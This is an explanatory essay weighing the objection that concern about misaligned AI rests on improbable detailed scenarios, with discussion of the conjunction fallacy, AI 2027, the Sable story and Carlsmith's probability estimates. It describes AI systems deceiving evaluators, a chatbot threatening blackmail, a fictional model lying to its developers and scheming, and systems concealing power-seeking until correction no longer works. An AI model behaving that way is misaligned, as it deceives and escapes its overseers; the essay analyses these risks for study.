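# Does the case for caution about misaligned AI depend on predicting one specific future?

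## What does the objection say, and what is it aimed at?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned if it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers argue that misalignment in very capable systems could lead to catastrophe, even human extinction, and that governments and AI companies should take precautions before such systems exist. One objection is that this worry depends on detailed stories about the future, and that planning for any one of them is a mistake. The objection has no standard version. Critics argue for different parts of it on different grounds, so a reply to one part may not answer another.

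### Misalignment, loss of control and superintelligence

Misalignment need not be dramatic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. The chatbot counts as misaligned simply because nobody intended that output. The review describes two ways this can happen. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them correct more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

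Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. Official definitions differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from people losing the ability to “reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model”. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

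Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. The chatbot that threatened its user was misaligned, but nobody lost control of it. Conversely, a person could instruct an obedient system to disable other people's oversight. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption from AI could cause people to lose control even if no AI system gains any.

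Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Most of the well-known disaster stories involve it, but the argument for concern can start from less capable AI.

### The general case for concern

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the argument in three steps before criticising it. (“X-risk” is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a disaster of similar finality.) By superhuman AI she means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In paraphrase, the steps are:

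1. If people build superhuman AI, any given system will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it works towards some outcome.
2. The outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

The support for the first step is partly economic, since a goal-directed system saves its owner the work of figuring out how to meet an objective. Training may also produce such systems unintentionally. The argument for the second step is that nobody knows how to reliably give a powerful system a particular goal, and that a great many goals give a system reason to acquire resources and influence. Grace gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for some time,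 then do blatant harm once it had enough influence to pursue revenue in other ways.

The third step in the outline is that superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly, through new technology or a cycle of self-improvement, or might accumulate power and resources gradually until humans had little say. The step holds if either of these is true. The outline doesn't include a specific year, company or country.

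Grace thinks the outline has real gaps. A system can pursue a goal without searching for every possible way to achieve it, much as an employee can follow a job description. Small differences between an AI system's values and ours might be tolerable, since people already differ from one another. The same three steps, with "corporation" substituted for "AI", would also seem to prove that companies are about to end the world. She tentatively concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. These doubts are all about whether the premises are true, and they would be just as strong if nobody had ever written a scenario, a concrete story of how events could unfold, with actors, steps and often dates.

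With those contested premises pared back, the general case for concern is that very capable AI with unintended aims could cause catastrophe, without specifying how or when. This is much weaker than Grace's outline, in which "probably" appears twice and "very likely" once. The weaker claim is harder to refute but also less informative, which matters for policy.

### Paths, endings and policies

Discussions of AI risk mix three kinds of claims. Some are about how events will unfold, for example that a company will automate its own research in a certain year and the resulting system will hide its aims from the staff. Some are about the final outcome, such as people losing control to systems whose aims they reject. Others are about what to do now, such as requiring a licence to train the most powerful models.

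Evidence against one sequence of events doesn't rule out its outcome, because other sequences could also lead to it. Even a forecast that everyone accepts doesn't settle a policy. Whether to require licences also depends on what they cost, who bears the burden, and what they would do if the forecast turned out wrong.

Published arguments vary in how specific a path to catastrophe they describe. The research group AI Impacts has compiled ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and none of them depends on a story with specific dates. The most general doesn't mention misalignment and has only two premises, that AI will have very large impacts on society and that large impacts generally raise the chance of large risks. Another is that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive and coordination abilities, so AI with abilities superior to ours would dominate us. A more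 specific four-step argument, related to Grace's outline, includes the claim that there will be AI agents with bad goals but leaves open how they gain power. The most specific are scenarios such as AI 2027, which give actors and dates for each development.

The length of that list should not count for too much. AI Impacts itself points out that the arguments often concern the same scenarios and draw on the same evidence. Some of the arguments are also not about misaligned AI. One concerns people who use AI to bring about futures that most others would consider catastrophic, and another concerns the faster development of dangerous technologies other than AI.

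A more general argument is more likely to be sound, because it asserts less, but it also gives less guidance. "AI will change society enormously, so we should shape it" could support limits on military AI, rules against discrimination, or research into alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend). An advocate who wins agreement with that sentence still needs a further argument for any measure that makes sense only in one particular scenario. So if defenders reply that the case for caution does not depend on any single scenario, they must then defend their policies without relying on one.

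### The three forms of the objection

The objection concerns how to reason about a future that nobody has seen. Most criticism of AI risk instead disputes a premise, and the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts it into five groups: superintelligence will not arrive, or not soon; it could not take over; it would not want to; people will solve the problem in time; or a takeover would be good. A person could raise the objection discussed here without taking a side on any of the five.

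In its probability form, the objection is that futures with misaligned AI are unlikely because they require so many details or assumptions to hold. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, gives that scenario a very small probability of coming true exactly as written. He adds that people love vivid scenarios and are poor at estimating their probability. Other critics direct the same complaint at the argument behind the scenarios. One reader of the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* commented that a case for doom with so many separate assumptions could hardly have a high probability. This version is broader because it would apply even if nobody wrote scenarios.

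The predictability form of the objection is that nobody can foresee the results of such a large technological change, so no particular future should guide us. The economist Tyler Cowen argued for it in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that no one at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea what would follow, and that the right attitude to predictions of AI catastrophe is “radical agnosticism”.

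The planning form of the objection is that policy designed for one future wastes effort, or does harm, if a different future arrives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that nonproliferation (policy that limits how many actors can build or obtain powerful AI) might help to contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power and make more ordinary AI risks worse. They prefer resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep functioning. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the same institute in 2026, they apply the objection mainly to misuse, arguing that precautionary restrictions rest on harms that may not happen, or may not happen in the way anyone predicted.

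### Why one form can stand without the others

A critic can think a misaligned-AI future fairly likely and still reject plans that revolve around it. Michael Nielsen comes close to this position in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He takes the risk of extinction seriously and emphatically does not deny that AI systems could go out of control, but he objects that fixing on this one scenario “leads to badly mistaken actions”. He argues that worried people go into alignment research, which makes AI systems more attractive as products, and that better products speed the arrival of systems that could help someone engineer a virus, for example. Nielsen sees the central danger as the power that such systems confer, whoever or whatever uses it. One can doubt his account of the effects of alignment research, but it doesn't require misalignment to be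 improbable.

Cowen rejects the forecasts and urges society to press ahead with AI, but he also supports alignment research and has funded some of it. Someone who fully accepts the probability form of the objection might still want precautions, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

Some forms of the objection are in tension with each other, which critics who use all three together tend to overlook. Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that probabilities for AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no useful class of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, this applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, so a critic who calls a misaligned-AI catastrophe very improbable needs some other support for that estimate.

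The planning form of the objection still depends on a real chance that a different future arrives. Someone nearly certain of an uncontrollable superintelligence would have little reason to be swayed by how badly nonproliferation works in other futures. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. But their policy argument depends only on the weaker assumption that nobody yet knows which future is coming.

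### What would count as success

At minimum, the objection could defeat one story. A critic needs only to show that an essential detail is false, or that the details are improbable when taken together. Marcus could be entirely right about AI 2027 in this sense. Whether anything follows for AI risk in general is a separate question, and Nielsen thinks many people get it wrong by dismissing existential risk from AI because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. However, his own alternative does not rescue the general case about misalignment, because it concerns what people could do with powerful AI as well as what AI could do by itself.

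Defeating the general case takes more. A critic would have to show that very capable systems will not have harmful unintended aims, or that they could not act on those aims by any route, fast or slow. Objecting to the number of assumptions might also work, if there are many and the argument needs all of them. Pointing out that the future is unknown is not, on its face, enough, because someone who cannot foresee how events will end cannot rule out a bad ending.

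The case for caution would be the hardest to defeat, because it can hold even if the forecasts are considerably weakened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records deep disagreement among experts about loss of control and describes its likelihood, nature and timing as uncertain, but still concludes that managing it could require substantial advance preparation. To overturn that conclusion, a critic must show that preparation is not worthwhile even under such uncertainty, and the answer may differ between measures. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, reject nonproliferation but recommend early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers, because they think these would help whatever AI turns out to be.

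## Does adding detail to a story make it less likely?

Adding a detail to a story never makes it more likely and nearly always makes it less likely. The probability form of the objection starts from the conjunction rule, which says that P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any events A and B. The rule holds because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. For example, a company is less likely to lose control of an AI system in March 2028 than to lose control of one at any time, because the loss could also happen in another month. The rule applies whether or not A and B influence each other, and the two probabilities are equal only when B is certain to accompany A.

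Most people accept the rule when they see it stated, but the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people break it when the extra detail makes a better story.

### Linda, the flood and the invasion of Poland

Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The psychologists asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

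The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. But when another 75 students saw the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. Students may also have read "probable" more loosely, as how well a description fits, for example. Yet 56 percent of 60 students still picked the longer statement when asked which one they would bet on to win $10. Training helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the error.

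Linda is a character sketch, but two other experiments used forecasts. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half of them judged a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California that caused a flood in which more than 1,000 people drowned. The average estimate was 2.2 percent for the flood and 3.1 percent for the earthquake and flood together. (These are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers.)

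The other experiment took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension at 0.47 percent.

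Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself, and the error appears only when one compares the groups. The figures show that people with forecasting experience can still make the error, but not how often people make it in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke it.

### Why a cause makes an event feel likelier

It is hard to estimate the probability of a diplomatic rupture with no context. An invasion of Poland gives a reason for one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A rupture is quite likely given an invasion, and on their account this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen, even though people don't deliberately answer the easier question.

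Students' answers to two questions about heart attacks support this explanation. In the first, 58 percent thought it more likely that a man picked at random from a health survey had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29 percent when the question instead paired his heart attack with a second, unrelated man being over 55. Each fact was as likely as before, but the second man's age did not help to explain the first man's heart attack.

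Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. One group of students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked how likely it was that he "killed one of his employees". Another group ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police", and rated it as more likely. The motive rules out killings done for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. Stories about misaligned AI are full of such causes and motives, because without them it would be hard to follow why anything happens.

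### AI 2027 and the Sable story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research. In January 2027 its system Agent-2 can triple the pace at which the company improves its algorithms, and in February China steals it. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the staff can barely follow the work. Training could not distinguish honesty from the appearance of honesty, except in narrow areas where people could check, so Agent-4 has ended up with aims that OpenBrain did not intend and is willing to scheme for them. Researchers discover that Agent-4 has been lying about research that could expose its misalignment. The news leaks, and the story splits into two endings.

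In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, wrongly believing it has solved the problem, and in mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a less capable model whose reasoning people can read and builds safer successors from it.

*AI 2027* offers its scenario partly as an illustration and partly as a forecast. It presents the scenario as one of many possible futures and says its authors wrote it because very few people had described any plausible path through the development of superintelligence. But they also call it their best guess and write that “Our goal is predictive accuracy”. They wanted claims concrete enough for people to check years later who had been right. It is therefore also fair to judge the scenario as a prediction.

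*AI 2027* was written by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) speaking only for himself, points out a side effect of this method in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Choosing the most plausible next step every time produces a story without surprises, but real years contain wars, scandals and sudden changes in the law. He calls the scenario “unrealistically smooth”. Adding a few strange events would make it more like real history but also less likely, because those particular events probably won't happen.

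Harms thinks that in the single most likely story, people lose control of AI around the end of 2027, but he puts the median date, with half the probability on either side, at around 2030 or 2031. The median is later because surprises can delay AI development by more than they can speed it up.

The Sable story is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. According to SuperSummary, a company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, an advanced model that reasons in strings of numbers rather than words, and sets it to work on a large batch of maths problems. By the end, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Sable has killed humanity with a cancer engineered in a laboratory.

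Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the story “isn't a prediction”. They wrote it because they see value in imagining the future concretely, and because a story can persuade where dry reasoning does not. They also concede that although each choice they made may seem plausible in isolation, it doesn't take many to make the whole path very unlikely, as the conjunction rule implies. Yudkowsky had made the same point against other people years earlier in *Conjunction Fallacy*, a blog post about the Istanbul experiment, where he invited readers to count the details that their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

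They claim that the ending is more predictable than the path, because many paths lead to it. The story includes several alternatives at some points to suggest this. Judging whether they are right requires arguments that a single story can't provide.

### A story with ten details

Suppose a story has ten details, each 80 percent likely given that all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the first two both happen is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. The chance is about 33 percent for the first five and 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, for all ten. A reader would find each step likely, even though the whole story is unlikely. This is true even if the details aren't independent, because each 80 percent already takes the earlier details into account.

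A single uncertain detail can lower a story's probability as much as ten fairly safe ones. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, recalled on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team had given one specific guess about the AI's goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A story that includes that goal can't be more likely than the goal itself, however plausible the other details are.

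But the 11 percent is the probability of one sequence. If the tenth detail is a catastrophe, then the probability of that catastrophe is at least 11 percent, because the story is one way for it to happen. Other stories with the same ending add to the total. If there were six more, each with a 5 percent chance, and at most one of the seven stories could come true, the total would be about 41 percent. These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about AI, and a critic can ask for evidence that each of the other six stories has a 5 percent chance.

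But the example's 11 percent chance of human extinction would be a very good reason for caution. Ten steps make the danger small only if the steps are also doubtful. At 50 percent each, their joint probability is about one in a thousand.

Some details can also be removed without changing the ending. The video makers AI in Context cut or simplified several plot points to fit their retelling of the Sable story into 40 minutes. Their *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the maths problems and the multiple waves of the pandemic as examples of what the book's version contains. If three of the ten details in the example above can be removed in this way, the other seven have a joint probability of about 21 percent. Joseph Carlsmith's argument is usually read as needing all its premises, and an argument like that can't be trimmed so easily.

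Harms rejects many details of AI 2027 but still agrees that humanity will probably lose control to AI and effectively die out. He expects no American company to have a clear lead, doubts that Agent-4 could exist as early as September 2027, and predicts a more chaotic world throughout. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since published a different story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. These writers share many assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ending is likely, but it does show that their belief in the ending doesn't depend on the details.

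Other details matter more. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) to the step where biological weapons kill everyone. He argues that a world with AI that powerful would also have far better defences, and that the scenario gives the new powers to only one side. He wants individuals to have their own AI systems that are loyal to them. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Buterin's objection is much better than a count of the details because, if he is right that people could defend themselves, replacing the biological weapons with some other method might not make the ending plausible.

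### Prediction, proof and illustration

A story as detailed as AI 2027 fails as a prediction of how events will go because, by the conjunction rule, all its details are very unlikely to be right together. This holds even if the story is the best available guess, since the most likely of a thousand possible stories can still be very unlikely. Detailed forecasts can be useful even so. Tversky and Kahneman compare a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 percent with one that it will be between 3 and 12. The second is more likely to be right, but the first may be more useful to someone who has to set prices.

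The coherence of a story is also poor evidence for its ending, because the experiments suggest that people give an event a higher probability when they hear a cause for it. The AI start-up Mechanize complains in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on vague theoretical arguments, parables and an entire part about Sable where readers would expect evidence. The complaint is right about Sable, since nobody should think extinction more likely merely because the story was gripping. But Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the first part of the book sets out the basic case, and that the story comes with caveats about being only an example. The basic case could be weak, but applying the conjunction rule to Sable can't show that it is.

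An illustration is meant to show only that something could happen. Some people doubt that a computer program could kill anybody, and one story with feasible steps is enough to answer them, even if it is very unlikely to come true. Tversky and Kahneman accept this use of scenarios to stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. The conjunction rule is no objection to an illustration, but an infeasible step would be, which is another reason Buterin's criticism matters. Even a successful illustration doesn't establish much, however, since a great many things could happen.

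### What readers remember

A critic may reply that the label makes little difference, because readers and officials absorb the vivid version anyway. The Istanbul experiment gives this some support. The forecasters gave higher estimates when the question mentioned a Soviet invasion of Poland, even though nobody told them the invasion would happen. Most readers of AI 2027 are in a similar position, since they read the full story without first estimating the chance of the event by itself.

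The scenario's reception also suggests this. In November 2025 the authors added a note to *AI 2027* “to prevent misunderstandings”, saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In his review, Harms had wanted a more visible warning of this kind, because the original caveats were in places such as a footnote. A popular video about the scenario (transcript hosted by Coconote) describes it as a month-by-month prediction, and as predicting human extinction unless we make different choices. The video also shows a Washington politician saying that he has read the paper and is worried.

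The clip is weak evidence about officials, because it doesn't show what the politician believed beforehand or whether the story moved him more than the arguments did. Vivid detail can also put people off. A sceptical blogger at The NESS (2026) retold the race ending and called it a “sci-fi worst-case scenario”, though he acknowledged that it was not necessarily meant as a hard prediction.

The critic's reply is still a good reason to change how people present such stories, but it doesn't follow that readers overestimate the total risk. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios favours outcomes reached through a chain of likely steps over those that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. Someone absorbed in AI 2027 might overrate the path it describes and underrate all the others.

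In their experiments, students made fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. When students were asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent of them gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25 percent when the question was how many out of 100 men, and to 11 percent when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of AI 2027 could try something similar by imagining 100 ways the next decade might go, then estimating in how many of them people lose control of AI, and in how many of those it happens at a company like OpenBrain.

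## Must many things go wrong for disaster, or many things go right for safety?

The probability form of the objection is strongest when it targets the general argument rather than any particular scenario. A critic can argue that misaligned AI ends in catastrophe only if several separate claims are all true, so one can estimate the probability of each claim and multiply the estimates.

The best-known list of such claims is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which gives six premises for a catastrophe by 2070 and puts a probability on each. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to make the case for concern explicit enough for people to disagree with particular parts of it.

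### Carlsmith's six premises

The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to work out what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

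Every estimate after the first is a conditional probability. Carlsmith asks how likely the second premise is if the first is true, how likely the third is if the first two are true, and so on. For each premise, the last column below gives the probability that that premise and all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, in paraphrase (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
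|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
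| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave the second premise 80 percent because planning seems so useful for the work people want AI to do. The other 20 percent is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do that work just as well. He found the third premise much harder to judge. Developers choose systems by their measurable behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives, so unintended aims are likely. But training strongly against visible power-seeking might greatly reduce the problem, and fifty years is a long time to make progress. The premise also requires that people find dangerous systems attractive to deploy. That could happen because a system conceals its aims, or because its owners overrate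 their ability to control it or fear losing to a competitor.

The result is unstable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His own central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Fairly small changes to the premises' estimates can produce a revision of that size. For example, if the first five estimates were 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent and the last stayed at 95, the product would be just over 10 percent.

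A critic would emphasize that no entry in the table's middle column is below 40 percent, yet the total is only 5 percent, much as a story with many plausible details can be unlikely as a whole. Carlsmith saw the strength of this objection. He wrote that the whole picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong.

### Checkpoints on the way to disaster

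The critic can add that several of these steps give people a chance to stop the disaster. Before a dangerous system can disempower anyone, it has to get through testing, cause serious harm in use without provoking an effective response, and then defeat efforts to shut it down.

Carlsmith gives this possibility a lot of weight. He expects smaller failures to come first, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and thinks people may well contain them. After a frightening incident, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. His precedents are nuclear power, which countries like the United States use less partly because of accidents, and human cloning, which people have avoided mainly for ethical reasons. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still be very far from the end of human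 control.

But his estimates already account for the chance that people intervene. If the first three premises are true, he gives a 35 percent chance that the damage never reaches the trillion-dollar scale, and a 60 percent chance that it goes no further if it does. Together these give about a 74 percent chance that the damage never goes beyond that scale. A critic who lowers the 5 percent total because people would intervene counts the intervention twice.

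The checkpoints could also fail together. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, capabilities may grow so quickly that people have little time to learn from one failure before the next. Safer methods may cost more, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A system with long-term aims might behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk of being corrected. People could then infer very little from its good record about what it will do later.

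A more optimistic estimate comes from a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harms, the MIRI researcher, sets out the blogger's five stages in a reply to the review:

- There is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds AI capable of seizing power.
- If somebody does, there is a 70 percent chance that the ordinary course of training makes it safe enough.
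- If that fails, there is a 70 percent chance that better alignment methods succeed.
- If those fail too, there is a 60 percent chance that an AI system alarms people by trying something terrible before it is strong enough, and that they respond by shutting such systems down.
- If even that doesn't happen, there is a 20 percent chance that AI could not defeat humanity anyway.

Catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. Without the near miss in the fourth stage, it would be 6.5 percent. Bentham's Bulldog calls himself an optimist by the standards of people who have studied the question, but he thinks a person is much more likely to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and he encourages his readers to work on alignment.

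### The multiple-stage fallacy

About ten years before Harms's reply, Yudkowsky described an error in this style of reasoning, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. As Harms reports it, the fallacy has three parts. People don't revise their beliefs enough when they suppose that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result, so they treat optional stages as necessary. And they prefer middling probabilities to extreme ones, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

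An invented example shows how much the failure to revise can matter. Suppose that a disaster takes four steps, and that we are equally likely to live in either of two kinds of world. In one, people are careless and each step has a probability of 0.9. In the other, people are careful and each step has a probability of 0.1. The average probability of each step is 0.5, and multiplying the four averages gives 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent.

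The chance of all four steps is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 66 percent, in the careless worlds and one in ten thousand in the careful worlds. Averaging the two gives the true figure of 33 percent, more than five times the first answer.

Multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer because each step that happens is evidence about which world we live in. If the first step happens, the chance that we live in a careless world rises from 50 to 90 percent, so the second step has a probability of 82 percent, not 50. If each earlier step happens, the third has a probability of 89 percent and the fourth 90. With AI, the steps could share a cause in a similar way. A society that deploys systems it doesn't understand and fails to react to a series of alarming incidents probably won't react well to the next one.

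The reluctance to give high probabilities matters more as the list gets longer. Suppose a claim is in fact 90 percent likely and someone splits it into 20 steps, each conditional on the ones before. The steps must then average about 99.5 percent. A person who gives each step 95 percent may feel very confident, but the product is only 36 percent.

Treating optional steps as necessary is a different kind of mistake, because it leaves out other routes to disaster. For example, Carlsmith notes that people might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy one that never looked attractive. He therefore describes his 5 percent as a lower bound, though he would add only perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. He also says he would be a lot less worried if he learned that one of the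 premises was false, which suggests that he thinks most of the danger depends on them.

Harms believes that Bentham's Bulldog leaves out more than this, including a gradual loss of influence as AI outcompetes people. Harms also mentions the deliberate misuse of an obedient superintelligence, but Bentham's Bulldog estimates that risk separately, at 8 percent, and it doesn't belong in an estimate of the danger from misalignment.

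### When multiplying is valid

None of this makes it a mistake to multiply probabilities. For any three events A, B and C, the chance of all three is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule holds however strongly the events influence one another. In the example with two kinds of world, the conditional probabilities are about 50, 82, 89 and 90 percent, and their product is the correct 33 percent. Carlsmith also points out that some conclusions really do need many conditions to hold, and that a person who estimates the conclusion in one go may simply overlook them. It is therefore not enough to accuse somebody of the multiple-stage fallacy. The accuser has to say which conditional probability is too low, or which route is missing.

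In his defense, Bentham's Bulldog says he explicitly assumed that the earlier escapes had failed before estimating the chance of the next. He contrasts his stages with those the statistician Nate Silver used to judge Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. A candidate who had got through the first three stages would very probably get through the rest, but he thinks a world with misaligned AI agents and no warning might still avoid extinction.

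Harms replies that people can say "given the earlier stages" without really imagining a world where those stages happened. He objects in particular to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step, and shows the danger by applying the same method in the other direction. To survive the next hundred years, humanity must survive each one. Somebody who knows nothing special about 2093 might think a 99 percent chance of surviving that year sounds reasonable. Giving every year the same number implies a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone within the century. The multiplication is correct, but the result depends on a yearly figure chosen because it sounds modest.

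Carlsmith tried to check for such effects. He compressed the argument into three premises and gave them 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again multiply to about 5 percent. He also rewrote the premises as ways things could go well. As he admits, these checks are weaker than they look, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent.

Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for its six premises. In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of premises, reviewers who gave a higher probability for one also tended to give a higher probability for the other. One explanation is that a reviewer's general outlook influenced every answer, including those that were supposed to assume the earlier premises were true. But there were few reviewers, the 15 comparisons overlap, and a difference between two reviewers doesn't show that either of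 them reasoned badly.

This pattern helps explain why estimates of the total can be so far apart. A person who gives each of the six premises 90 percent gets a total of 53 percent, while a person who gives each 60 percent gets less than 5 percent. A difference of 30 percentage points on each premise therefore leads to totals that differ by a factor of more than ten.

### When survival is the chain

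Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in 2022 that survival is improbable because many things have to go right. He was answering people who thought he was predicting an improbable sequence of misfortunes. For survival, he argued, researchers must solve hard technical problems, the teams that build AI must handle it sensibly, and the world may have to coordinate. If, for example, survival takes five successes and each has a 60 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 8 percent. Soares put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at over 90 percent.

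Anyone who objects to multiplying the probabilities of failures must be equally careful about multiplying those of successes, and Soares accepts this. He agrees that the successes he thinks survival requires are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. If people are much more competent than he thinks, every success becomes more likely. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate probabilities, and no number of extra problems can push it below the chance that he is wrong about human competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the American government's handling of COVID-19, including its obstruction of private testing.

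The example with two kinds of world also applies to Soares's argument, with the same numbers. If survival requires all four steps to succeed, multiplying the averages gives a 6 percent chance of survival, but the correct answer is again 33 percent. A shared cause makes it more likely that all the steps happen, and also more likely that none do. It therefore raises the risk of disaster if disaster requires every failure, and lowers it if survival requires every success.

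It matters which description is right, because one success is enough to prevent catastrophe if catastrophe needs four failures, while one failure is enough to cause it if survival needs four successes. Probably neither is true of the whole problem. Soares himself says that some of the successes could substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make global coordination unnecessary.

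The two structures can also fit inside each other. Suppose humanity survives if it either aligns powerful AI or reliably catches and disables the dangerous systems. If alignment has a 60 percent chance, and catching the dangerous systems has a 50 percent chance if alignment fails, the risk is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. But if alignment itself requires three successes, each with a 60 percent chance given the ones before, its overall chance is only about 22 percent, and the risk rises to about 39 percent. The numbers are made up, but they show how a critic and a defender can each describe part of the problem correctly and get very different totals.

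### Four ways to survive

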